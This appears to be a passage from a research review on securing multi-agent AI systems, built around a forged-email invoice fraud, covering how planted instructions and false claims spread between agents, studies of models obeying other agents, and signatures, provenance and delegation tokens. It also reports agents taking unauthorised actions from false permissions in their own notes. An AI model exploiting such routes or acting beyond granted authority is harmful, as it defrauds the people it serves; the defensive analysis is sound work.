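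The same researchers built an agent called Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without approval. On a similar model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the whole benchmark. FIDES needed about 37 but completed slightly more tasks, 75.7% compared with Prudentia's 73.2%.

Part of the saving in approvals comes from asking the user to endorse a whole email instead of each action it calls for. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential action. Without endorsement, the user would have to approve all ten actions, but Prudentia can ask them to endorse the email once and then do all ten jobs. Fewer interruptions should leave people more attentive, but each decision now covers more. If someone has planted an eleventh job in the list and the user doesn't notice, the agent will treat that job as trusted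 too.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how often Prudentia asked a person for approval on tasks without attacks. They assumed that the person would stop any harmful action, but didn't test whether people would notice one.

They suggest that the request for approval should show where the data came from, using labels that an attacker can't alter. For the invoice team, a request that reads only "Update supplier's bank details?" gives the clerk little basis for a decision. If it also shows that the new number came from an outside email and differs from the one on file, the clerk has a reason to phone the supplier before approving the change.

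## How manipulation passes from one agent to another

A clerk can question an account number from an outside email only if the approval request still shows where the number came from. In a team of agents, several agents have to pass along the source, and most of them see only another agent's summary of the email. If a summary leaves out the source, a false claim can reach the payment agent as a routine message, even if no agent obeyed a planted instruction.

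### The forged email's path through the invoice team

Suppose an employee asks the coordinator to deal with the day's mail from suppliers. The mail reader opens the forged email and has everything a careful clerk would want to check, including the sender's address. It then reports to the coordinator that the supplier has changed banks, and gives the new account number. The report states the change as fact and leaves out that the claim came from someone writing from that address.

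The coordinator then tells the supplier-records agent to record the new number. The mail reader supplied the number to report what the sender wanted, but the coordinator is now using it as grounds for changing a record. The supplier-records agent receives an ordinary task from the agent that always gives it tasks, and nothing in the task shows that a stranger asked for the change.

The approval can lose its limits in the same way. Suppose the compliance checker allows the team only to keep the new account number on file until someone has phoned the supplier. If the team records this in the shared memory only as "new account approved", the payment agent may take it as permission to pay.

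According to Yang and colleagues, the recurring failure when authority passes along a chain of agents is that its origin, purpose or scope gets lost. Each handover can be valid on its own, since the mail reader is supposed to summarise mail and the coordinator is supposed to assign tasks. Someone who checked the messages one at a time might find nothing wrong. To see the theft, they would have to trace the payment back to the email.

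### What summaries leave out

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured how much protection a summary can remove. They gave agents 180 questions about invented facts, each with two possible answers, and a store of files to search for the right one. The store held the genuine record and one or more forgeries supporting the wrong answer. Every forgery had signs that a careful reader could notice, such as a missing catalogue line.

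The researchers used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The coordinator, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, either searched the files itself or relied on a report from another model. The table shows how many of the 180 questions got the forger's answer.

| Product and forgery | Coordinator reads the files | Cheaper model works alone | Cheaper model reports to coordinator | Equally strong model reports to coordinator |
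|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged file | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged file | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The errors came from having a less careful model read the evidence for the coordinator. Delegation alone did not cause them, because the coordinator did as well with an equally strong assistant as it did alone. It also made no errors in either product when a cheaper model reported on a store without forgeries.

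In the test with five forged files, Opus 5 remarked on the missing catalogue information every time it read the forgery directly. The cheaper model's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. The coordinator accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). The warning probably helped, but it did not protect as well as reading the file directly. With one forged file, the link between missing warnings and errors was much weaker and could be due to chance.

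These results apply to forgeries that the coordinator would have caught. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a different kind of forgery 172 times out of 180 when it read the files itself, so delegation could not have raised that number much.

An agent that sees only other agents' reports, and not the original source, may add almost no protection. In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby had five models combine reports from other agents. When a reporting agent had been misled, the combining model repeated that agent's error in 751 of 757 cases. When the combining models also received the source, they made no errors in 780 cases.

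This undermines a tempting calculation. If three agents each missed 10% of forgeries independently, only 0.1% would get past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if the second and third agents see only the first one's summary and repeat 99% of its errors, the share is nearly 10%:

0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.098

Letting the coordinator open the original email would help it notice a forgery, but would also expose it to any instructions planted in the text. The designs in the previous section keep the planning model away from outside text for that reason. The company could instead have software label the account number as untrusted, as FIDES does, so that the warning does not depend on what the mail reader reports.

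An agent's summaries can also record permissions it doesn't have. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared the notes that long-running agents write to themselves with a record of what they were allowed to do. The tests used small open models and involved no attacker. In one set of runs, one model's notes contained a false permission 0.1% of the time, and the other's 1.3%. In some notes, an approval to delete one record was extended to others, and some notes were based on an approval that a person had withdrawn.

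Chu then restarted the agents from the same point with the false permissions replaced by neutral text. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 of 120 runs to 7, and in a later set from 17 of 48 to 11. False permissions were rare, but agents did act on them. An outsider whose email arrives after such a note might not need to get any approval.

### Messages, memory, tasks and joint decisions

A message can influence only the agents that receive it, but they may pass it on. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that planted instructions, copied from agent to agent, led teams running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions over 80% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

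Shared memory lets a claim outlast the conversation it came from. Deleting the forged email does not remove the false account number from the file on open cases, or anything other agents have since written based on it. Jing and colleagues warn that shared memory makes an attack much harder to undo than it would be with a single agent.

When one agent delegates a task to another, a claim in outside content can lead to an action. Yang and colleagues trace an example in which outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one that can write code or send email. The attacker then uses authority that the first agent to read the content never had.

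When agents make a decision jointly, it appears to have independent support even if they all relied on the same source. Suppose the company requires both the compliance checker and the coordinator to approve a new account. If both rely on the mail reader's summary, their two approvals are based on one unverified email. Voting has the same problem, because agents that share a model or a source may all make the same mistake.

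### Whether models trust other agents more than people

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) claim that every model they tested would run a harmful program when another agent asked it to, though some refused when a user asked. They tested 18 models in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sent the request in the user's prompt, in a document the model retrieved, or through another agent.

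| Where the request came from | Models that ran the program at least once |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages are the share of models that Lupinacci and colleagues called vulnerable, meaning the model ran the program at least once in up to 18 tries. A model that ran it only 10% of the time would have an 85% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 independent tries. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that every request from another agent succeeded.

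The difference between the rows also depends on just three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which resisted at least one of the other routes. The agent that received the colleague's request had one job, to carry out instructions from other agents. It may have obeyed because of that job and not because it trusted agents more than people. A cleaner test would keep the agent's job and the request the same and change only the stated sender.

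*Not Just RLHF* (2026) comes closer to that, although it tested beliefs instead of harmful requests. On 400 humanities questions, a model accepted a wrong answer 44% of the time when a user asserted it and 75.75% when a group of named peers did. When the model saw several anonymous opinions, the rate was 35.75% if the prompt didn't say that they agreed and 81% if it did. Most of the effect seems to come from the claimed agreement, and naming the peers added nothing.

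Other results are also mixed. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studied 1,488 interaction chains in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information, and found that more trust between agents was associated with more risk. However, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found that most of the older models it tested sent more money to people than to other agents in a game.

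Wang and Mannby tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these three gave up a correct answer just because another agent contradicted it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 38% of the time. This only partly updates the 2025 results, because it shows that some recent models resist another agent's unsupported statement but does not show whether they would refuse another agent's harmful command.

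The same three models were much easier to mislead with a forged document, changing their answers between 91% and 100% of the time in a simulated test that gave them no files to search. Models also accepted a false report more often when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated (102 of 120 cases, or 85%) than when the same wording arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39, or 46%).

A coordinator that correctly refuses an order passed on by a mail-reading agent might still accept a false account number in the same report.

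### How the pattern of connections changes reach

Engineers can connect a team of agents in several patterns. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, every agent communicates only with a central coordinator. In a complete graph, or mesh, every agent can communicate with every other.

A simple calculation shows how the pattern affects reach. Suppose the mail reader is misled, each message it sends has a 50% chance of misleading the recipient, and misled agents pass the claim on with the same chance. In a five-agent team, the average number of other agents misled would be:

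| Pattern | Calculation | Other agents misled |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, with the mail reader at one end | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 | about 0.9 |
| Star, with the coordinator in the middle | 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Complete graph | 4 × 0.5, before anyone passes the claim on | at least 2 |

How far manipulation spreads also depends on which agent is misled first. In the star, a misled coordinator would mislead two others on average, because it can reach all four directly. But the coordinator is also the only place where the company could check every message.

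Real teams don't follow this arithmetic neatly, partly because the pattern of connections also determines how much each agent knows about the task. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to teams, all running on GPT-4o. The teams had the same specialists, connected in different ways. The table shows the share of harmful tasks completed.

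| Type of task | One agent | Star | Chain | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star was the worst pattern for browsing and the best team pattern for the other two types of task. Hagag and colleagues think browsing specialists in the star missed the harm because each received only a small step, such as clicking a button. In the complete graph, every agent could see the whole request and refuse it. For code, the chain ran from design through coding and review to testing, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

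The desktop figures are less reliable than the others. They come from 44 tasks, so the gap between one agent and the star is two tasks.

The attacker in these tests was the user, and the researchers measured harmful work completed, not how far a false claim spread. The ranking might be different for an outsider's email, because showing the full text to every agent would give the outsider more agents to influence, whereas showing them all a user's full request gives more of them a chance to refuse it.

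Giving the agents a shared memory did not consistently help either. It cut harmful coding from 20.6% to 15.0% in the complete graph but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star. The choice of model could matter more than any of these design decisions. Across the team designs that varied the agents' roles, GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks and at most 3% of the browsing tasks.

### Four ways interaction can affect an attack

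An attack on a team may succeed for reasons unrelated to the team. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play, each requiring a different comparison.

An effect is inherited if a single agent would show it to much the same extent. If the invoice team saves a thief's account number because none of its agents can tell a forged email from a real one, a single agent doing all five jobs might save it just as often. The company could test this by giving a single agent the same model, tools, permissions and emails, and comparing its results with the team's.

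An effect is amplified when a single agent is also vulnerable, but interaction between agents makes the attack more likely to succeed, or makes the damage wider or longer lasting. In browsing tests by Hagag and colleagues, for example, one agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks, while a team arranged in a star completed 31%. We again compare the team with a matched single agent, but now the size of the difference matters.

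Some effects appear only when agents or pieces of information combine. Suppose a company buys steel from two suppliers. One agent tells supplier A that the company spent $100,000 on steel last year, which seems harmless. Another agent mentions that the company has only one other steel supplier. Supplier A knows that it received $60,000, so it can work out that its rival received $40,000, although neither agent disclosed that figure. To show such an effect, researchers have to test each piece alone and then all the pieces together. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Arif, Lou and Zheng that did this with planted instructions split into fragments.

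Other failures, such as two agents secretly coordinating their approvals, can only happen in a team. Researchers can't study these by comparing the team with a single agent, so they have to keep the team and change the relationship between its members. They could cut the private channel between the two approvers, or give each one its own source of information, and then measure whether their decisions still matched.

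### What published evaluations compared

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 tested inherited or amplified effects, for which a single agent is the natural comparison. Only six of the 21 made that comparison. The other 15 showed that an attack could succeed against a team, but not whether using a team made success more likely.

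One of the six, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025), concluded that widely used team designs introduce weaknesses. The six do not include the study by Hagag and colleagues, so the audit doesn't cover every useful comparison. The audit also found 36 works on effects with no meaningful single-agent version. Testing such an effect requires changing the relationship being studied, which 12 of the works did and 24 did not. Some of the 36 also tested effects that have a single-agent version, so they fall into both groups.

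The thirteen works that calculated an "attack success rate" also differed in which events they counted. Suppose researchers run the invoice team 100 times under attack. The mail reader is misled in 40 runs, the coordinator in 20 of those, and the payment agent in 10, sending money to the thief each time. The attack success rate is 40% if success means misleading any agent, 10% if it means stealing money, and 14% if it means the share of agents misled across all runs (70 of 500). Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are counting and, when they make claims about spread, report how far an attack got at each stage.

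Records of how attacks spread were also incomplete. Twenty of the 44 works used full logs of what the agents did, but only one of those was coded as mapping which events depended on which. A log might show that the mail reader received a false number and that the payment agent later used it. Showing that the mail reader's message caused the payment would require a further test, such as rerunning the case without that message.

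In 42 of the 44 works, the team's membership stayed fixed. The other two let agents create new agents, but only under a single administrator. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a company's agents start working with agents from a supplier or a bank, one of the uses the Agent2Agent protocol was built for.

### When a team is safer

The evidence suggests that adding agents often makes a system less secure, but not always. In the GPT-4o tests where Hagag and colleagues varied the agents' roles and connections but kept memory private, teams completed more harmful tasks than a single agent in 16 of 24 comparisons, fewer in six, and the same share in two. For browsing, a coordinator with one assistant completed 5% of the harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent, because the coordinator refused more requests at the planning stage, before the assistant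 could act on them. The difference is only five tasks in 100, so it is modest evidence for this design.

Teams can also do worse than single agents without any attacker. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and nine-agent teams to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching more cases against the cost of treatment. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

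Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they found a problem they often treated it as someone else's. The same habit could help a thief if the supplier-records agent noticed an odd-looking account number but assumed the compliance checker had dealt with it. Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the coordinator write down the safety requirements and to give one agent the authority to fix any problem that threatened them.

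Whether a team is safer also depends on which single agent it replaces. In the test with five forged files, the cheaper model working alone gave the forger's answer 136 times out of 180, the team gave it 75 times, and the stronger model working alone gave it once. A company that had been using the cheaper model for everything would become safer by adding a strong coordinator, but one that had been using the stronger model would become less safe by handing the reading to a cheaper assistant. The second change is more likely because it saves money.

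## Identifying agents and authenticating their messages

So far, every message in the invoice team has come from the agent that appeared to send it. An attacker who can reach the network between the agents could also try to impersonate one of them. If the payment agent pays whenever it receives a request in the coordinator's name, the attacker can steal money without misleading any of the models.

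Before the payment agent acts on a request to pay a supplier $8,000, it needs to check which agent sent the request, whom that agent is acting for, and whether anyone changed the request on the way. Engineers solved most of this problem for ordinary software long ago, mainly with digital signatures, but the protocols that agents use include only part of the solution.

### How a digital signature works

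The sender has two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message, and the receiver uses the public key to check it:

signature = sign(private key, message)

check(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

Producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible, and each signature is valid only for the exact message that was signed. If an attacker changes $8,000 to $80,000 in a signed message, the signature check fails. A signature doesn't hide the message, so keeping it secret also requires encryption.

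The receiver also has to know whose public key it is using. An attacker can create a new pair of keys and publish the public one under the coordinator's name, and every signature the attacker makes will then pass the check. Someone has to vouch that a key belongs to a particular agent, and identity systems differ mainly in who does this.

The ordinary software around the model should hold the private key. If the key were in the model's context window, a planted instruction might get the agent to reveal it.

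### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the payment agent runs on its own server and the coordinator has never used it before. A fully authenticated exchange would have five steps:

1. The coordinator downloads the payment agent's Agent Card. In the Agent2Agent protocol, this is a file that describes what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in.
2. The coordinator checks the card's signature and decides whether it trusts the signer.
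3. The two agents prove their identities to each other.
4. The coordinator sends a signed request that names the sender, the receiver, the employee it is acting for and the payment. The request also contains an expiry time and a random ID.
5. The payment agent checks the signature and each of these details before it pays.

The second step needs care because software can write the same card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and either change would invalidate the signature. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol now specifies a standard form that both sides convert the card into before signing or checking it.

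Without this check, an attacker could substitute a false card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, warns that a false card can redirect requests to another server or remove a login requirement. A card can also contain a planted instruction, which the coordinator's model may read. A valid signature would identify who published the instruction but wouldn't stop the model from reading it.

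In the third step, the payment agent's server presents a certificate for its web domain. The coordinator usually presents an access token, a temporary pass issued by an authorization server. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. It is safer for the payment agent to choose a random number and ask the coordinator to sign it with its private key. The signature proves that the coordinator has the key without revealing it.

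The expiry time and the ID protect against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine request and sends it again. The signature on the copy is valid because nothing in the request has changed, so the payment agent might pay the $8,000 twice. To prevent this, the agent keeps a list of the IDs it has processed and refuses repeats. If requests expire after five minutes, it can delete each ID after that time, because it would refuse the old request anyway. The signature has to cover the ID and the expiry time, or the attacker could replace them.

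A sender's identity doesn't show whom the sender is acting for. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives an example of a token that names a person and, nested inside, each agent acting for that person, but AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. The example token also lists the agents' permissions, which are a separate problem from identity.

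### What the two protocols require

Agent2Agent reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, had a major revision in July, but neither protocol covers the whole exchange.

| Protection | Agent2Agent 1.0 | Model Context Protocol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who is calling | Required for every request, by a method the receiving agent declares | Optional, but servers that use it over the web need a token with every request |
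| Signature on the published description | Optional, though clients should check one before they trust a card | None |
| Signature on each message | None | None |
| Lifetime of access tokens | The company decides | The company decides, but servers must refuse expired tokens |

An Agent2Agent message has no field for the sender's name. According to AGNTCY, it has fields for the content, several IDs, extra data and a role, which shows only whether the message came from the "user" side or the "agent" side. The receiver identifies the sender by the login details sent with the request. If the coordinator saves the message in the shared memory or forwards it, the next agent has no way to check who wrote it.

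Agent2Agent requires encrypted connections for production systems, which makes it hard for an outsider to alter or record a message in transit. Unsigned messages are therefore a bigger problem when they pass through other agents or stay in storage. A company can add signatures through an extension to the protocol, but both agents have to support it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes proof of identity optional, as the previous version did. Servers that use it must check that each token was issued for them, and must not accept or pass along any other. For instance, if someone stole the supplier-records agent's token for the supplier database, the bank's server would have to refuse it.

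Two comparisons of agent protocols came out shortly before these versions. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) warned in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that Agent2Agent did not limit how long tokens stayed valid, so a thief could use a stolen one hours later to repeat a hotel booking. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues made the same criticism in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (February 2026). They added that software using the Model Context Protocol recognises servers by name and description, without cryptographic proof, so it could mistake a malicious server with a similar name for the real one.

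Anbiaee et al. and Louck et al. both judged Agent2Agent from documents. Anbiaee et al. rated the risks from the protocols' designs because few public deployments existed to study. Louck et al. describe Agent2Agent as using signatures to protect messages, but the message format in version 1.0 has no signature field.

Later versions of the protocols fixed some of these weaknesses. Agent Cards have been able to carry signatures since July 2025, but the specification did not define exactly how to make and check them until version 1.0. Signatures help against forged cards if both sides use them. The criticism about token lifetimes still applies.

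The July revision of the Model Context Protocol says that clients and servers should identify themselves in every exchange (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is weak evidence of identity, because the client just reports its own name and version number, and an impostor could report the same ones. The changes to tokens are more useful. The client must now check that any issuer named in an authorization server's reply is the expected one, and it may not use one authorization server's credentials with another. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) notes that none of these ideas are new, but expects them to make a system less likely to accept something issued for a different one.

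Louck and colleagues tested another protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, in which message signatures are optional. They found serious failures to protect messages from alteration when strict checking was off, and they recommend requiring a signature on every message.

### Who vouches for an agent

Several systems can connect a public key to an agent. SPIFFE is an existing standard for identifying workloads (running programs). Client ID Metadata Documents are a newer method that uses web addresses. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) don't depend on one central issuer. Two research designs from 2025, SAGA (Syros, Suri and colleagues) and BlockA2A (Zou, Liu and colleagues), add registries and rules for contact between agents.

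| System | How it identifies an agent | Whom the receiver has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A service inspects the running program and gives it a short-lived certificate or token | The people who run that service and the computers it inspects |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | The agent's ID is a web address where its owner publishes a public key | Whoever controls the web domain |
| Decentralised identifiers | The ID leads to a document containing the agent's public key | Whoever can change that document, which depends on the system |
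| SAGA | Users register their agents with a central Provider, which also stores their rules about who may contact them | The Provider |
| BlockA2A | Agents have decentralised identifiers, and a blockchain holds records for checking them and their actions | Enough of the blockchain's operators, and the programmers who wrote its rules |

SPIFFE would suit the invoice team because one company runs all five agents. But if the company ran all five inside a single program with one SPIFFE identity, the payment agent couldn't use that identity to tell the coordinator from the mail reader. The company would have to run them separately or give each its own key. Before the team could work with a supplier's agents, the two companies would have to agree to accept each other's certificates.

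Decentralised identifiers avoid the need for one issuer that everyone accepts, but a thief can also get an identifier. AGNTCY attaches a signed credential, called an "Agent Badge", to each identifier to describe the agent. A company that checks the badge can see who issued it, but must then decide whether to trust that issuer. Companies using Agent2Agent face a similar decision because it has no standard registry of agents. Ghumare points out that each company has to choose or build its own catalogue.

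SAGA makes this simpler by putting one organisation, the Provider, in charge. The Provider helps enforce users' rules about which other agents may contact their agents. The agents then communicate directly, using tokens that expire and allow a limited number of requests. However, an attacker who took over the Provider could interfere with every agent that depends on it.

BlockA2A spreads trust among the operators of a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter later. This record would help investigators establish what an agent had sent, but it would preserve false reports as well as true ones.

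A good identity design can also fail in the software that implements it. Louck and colleagues tested CORAL, another system that uses decentralised identifiers and a blockchain. They considered the design strong, but found critical failures in how the public version checked identities and permissions at one of its gateways.

### Standards work in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents. It proposed a project to test how companies could apply existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, which many services use to issue access tokens. NIST asked for comments on the paper, which did not set requirements. NIST also launched a wider initiative on agent standards the same month.

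The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a specification called Client ID Metadata Documents. The Model Context Protocol already recommends this method for clients that have not registered with an authorization server in advance. With it, a company doesn't have to register each of its agents with every partner and exchange a secret each time.

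Individuals have also submitted proposals to the IETF. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would let an agent reveal only some fields of its card, and others could still verify those fields. Anyone can submit a draft, so publication doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, proposes combining an agent's cryptographic identity with a trust score based on its behaviour. A score could help a company avoid agents with a bad record, but it would be less useful against what Anbiaee and colleagues call a "rug pull", in which an agent behaves well until others depend on it and then turns malicious. It also wouldn't help much when an honest agent with an excellent record is misled by a forged email.

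### A valid signature on a false report

Even if the invoice team adopts all five steps, the forged email can still mislead the mail reader. The mail reader's software then signs the false report correctly, and the coordinator confirms that the report came from the mail reader, is recent and has not changed since signing.

The report is authentic but not trustworthy, because the email misled the mail reader before its software signed the report. The coordinator also signs its own messages correctly, so every signature is valid even though the payment goes to the thief.

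Signatures would still have stopped other attacks. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the impostor who used an owner's display name would have failed if the agent's software had required a signature made with the owner's key. Signed records can also help a company find out which agent first reported a false account number, if no one has stolen an agent's key.

The company should be careful how it shows a model the result of a signature check. A label reading "verified" suggests that someone has checked the facts, so it might make models even readier to accept the delegated reports that Wang and Mannby found they trusted too easily. A label reading "sent by the mail reader" would be more accurate.

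### Attaching the source to a claim

A provenance record shows where the account number came from, which the mail reader's signature does not. When the forged email arrives, the company's mail server could sign a record of the sender's address, the time and a digital fingerprint of the text (a short code calculated from it). The mail reader would attach this record to the account number it reports. Software at the supplier database could then detect that the number came from an outside email, and a clerk could open the original.

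The mail reader can't alter the record without invalidating the mail server's signature. It could still leave the record out or attach one from a different email. The database software should therefore refuse any new account number that arrives without a record, and check that the number appears in the email. These checks don't depend on the mail reader's judgement, so they work even if it has been misled.

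Summarising messages makes them much harder to authenticate. A signature is valid only for the exact text that was signed, so the mail server's signature on an email doesn't authenticate a summary of it. Suppose an agent condenses 40 emails into a paragraph that includes the sentence "Three suppliers have changed banks and confirmed by telephone." If the model adds the sources itself, it may attach the wrong ones. Software could correctly list all 40 emails as sources, but a clerk checking the claim would not know which three to open.

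It would be safer to keep account numbers out of the summary and pass each one in a separate field with its own record. A claim that someone has confirmed a change should likewise come with a record of who made the call and which number they dialled. This takes more work than passing a paragraph between agents, but a company needs to do it only for the few facts that could be used to move money or release private data.

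The source also has to stay attached at every later step. Agent2Agent gives each task an ID, and the July version of the Model Context Protocol describes how to pass along identifiers that link related requests. Engineers can use these to reconstruct what happened, although Ghumare notes that each layer of such a system keeps its own records. But the supplier-records agent can't use the identifiers to find out where an account number came from.

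Even complete provenance can't show that a claim is true. In some cases of business email compromise, the thief takes over the supplier's real email account. The message then comes from the right address, the mail server records it correctly, and the bank account number in the database matches the one in the email. The company would still have to phone the supplier to find out that the bank account belongs to the thief.

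## Limiting the authority that agents pass to one another

Even if nobody phones the supplier, the company can limit what its agents are able to do with the false account number. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. This is harder in a team, because agents give one another tasks as they work, and each task comes with some authority to carry it out.

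### How proper steps add up to an improper payment

Suppose an employee asks the coordinator to pay the invoices due this week. The forged email then takes the path described earlier, and the coordinator has the supplier-records agent change the bank details before the payment agent pays. Each handover is valid on its own, but the employee did not ask for a change to a supplier's record. Neither the supplier-records agent nor the payment agent has the employee's request, so neither can detect that the change was not part of it.

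*HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording what a person has authorised, points out that when agents pass authority along a chain, the last agent has no standard way to check what that person authorised.

A person who approves the agents' actions may also see only part of what the agents will do. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that an approval screen may show one agent's general aim but not the payments and database changes that other agents will make as a result. This concern is plausible, but it comes from a list of threats drafted with generative AI and then reviewed by an expert, not from a documented failure.

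### The rule for safe delegation

An agent should never pass on more authority than it received. Let G₀ be the set of actions the employee allows the coordinator to take, G₁ the set the coordinator allows the next agent, and so on. The rule is

Gᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Gᵢ

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A misled agent may try to break this rule, so the software that carries out the final action should not rely on the last grant alone. It should allow only what every grant in the chain allows:

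authority at the end of the chain ⊆ G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Amounts and times work the same way, with the lowest limit and the earliest expiry applying to the whole chain.

For the invoice team, the grants might look like this:

| Grant | Permissions | Total it can pay | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to coordinator | read mail, read supplier records, pay invoices | $10,000 | 17:00 |
| Coordinator to mail reader | read mail | $0 | 10:00 |
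| Coordinator to payment agent | read supplier records, pay invoices | $8,000 | 12:00 |

The employee's grant doesn't include permission to change bank details, so the coordinator can't pass that permission to the supplier-records agent, however convincing the email is. Now suppose that a misled coordinator tries to let the payment agent pay up to $80,000 until midnight. The software would calculate

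limit = min($10,000, $80,000) = $10,000

expiry = the earlier of 17:00 and midnight = 17:00

The payment agent probably also has standing permission to pay larger sums from the company's bank account. It must not use that permission when a grant is too small, or it would become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

The subset rule alone doesn't stop agents from spending the same budget twice. If the coordinator gives two agents $8,000 each out of its $10,000, each grant satisfies the rule, but together the agents can pay $16,000. So the company also needs to keep a running total of all payments made under the employee's original grant.

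The rule also doesn't prevent misuse of authority that the employee did grant. If the employee had asked the coordinator to handle all of the day's supplier mail, that grant might well have included permission to change bank details, and the rule would have allowed saving the thief's account number. The company could leave that permission out of routine grants and have a clerk phone the supplier first, then grant it for only that supplier and one account number.

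### Tokens that carry the limits

The limits on what an agent may do need to be passed to it in a form that agents can't alter, because a misled agent might misstate them. An OAuth access token already does part of this, because it lists the permissions a user has approved, called scopes, and has an expiry time.

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) explains why this is a poor fit for agents. OAuth assumes that the program holding a token does what its user wants. That is reasonable for a program with fixed steps, but an agent chooses its next step partly from what it has just read. Several agents inside one program may also share a token, which causes the same confusion as a shared SPIFFE identity.

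According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth was also never designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to other agents. An extension can record that one agent is acting for another, which is acting for an employee, but Goswami notes that it leaves each service to decide what to do with that record. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed adding a signed credential that identifies the user and the agent and states what the user has allowed.

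Other tokens let an agent add restrictions but not remove them. In one such design, called a macaroon, the server that issues the token uses a secret key to calculate a code:

code₀ = f(secret key, original permissions)

Before passing the token on, the coordinator can add a limit and calculate a new code from the old one:

code₁ = f(code₀, "no more than $8,000")

It gives the payment agent the permissions, the new limit and code₁, but not code₀. The function f is practically impossible to reverse, so the payment agent can't recover code₀ and remove the limit. The payment agent can add further limits in the same way. The server can check the result by repeating the calculation from its secret key, and the agents don't need to contact the server at every handover.

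*AIP* (2026), which is separate from Fane's trust-score proposal, uses a related token called a Biscuit for chains of agents. It says that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed delegation tokens based on macaroons but had not released an implementation. Its own survey found no working protocol that combined tokens of this kind with detailed policies, records of completed work and support for both the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent.

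Goswami's Agentic JWT instead ties each token to one agent and one step of a workflow the company has registered. Goswami compares an ordinary scope to permission to enter a building, and this narrower token to permission to do one job inside. The server identifies each agent by a digital fingerprint of its instructions, tools and settings, and won't issue a token if the fingerprint has changed. In the invoice team, the payment agent could get a token for the payment step only if the workflow had already gone through the compliance check.

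Goswami tried this on a team of four agents that finds and repairs vulnerable software, and reports that the prototype blocked every threatening request. Goswami leaves the full results to a later publication, so this is only weak evidence. A company would have to re-register an agent whenever it changed the agent's instructions or tools. A working agent's prompt changes constantly as it takes in new text, and Goswami acknowledges that the system's ability to tell normal changes from injections needs testing in a range of real situations.

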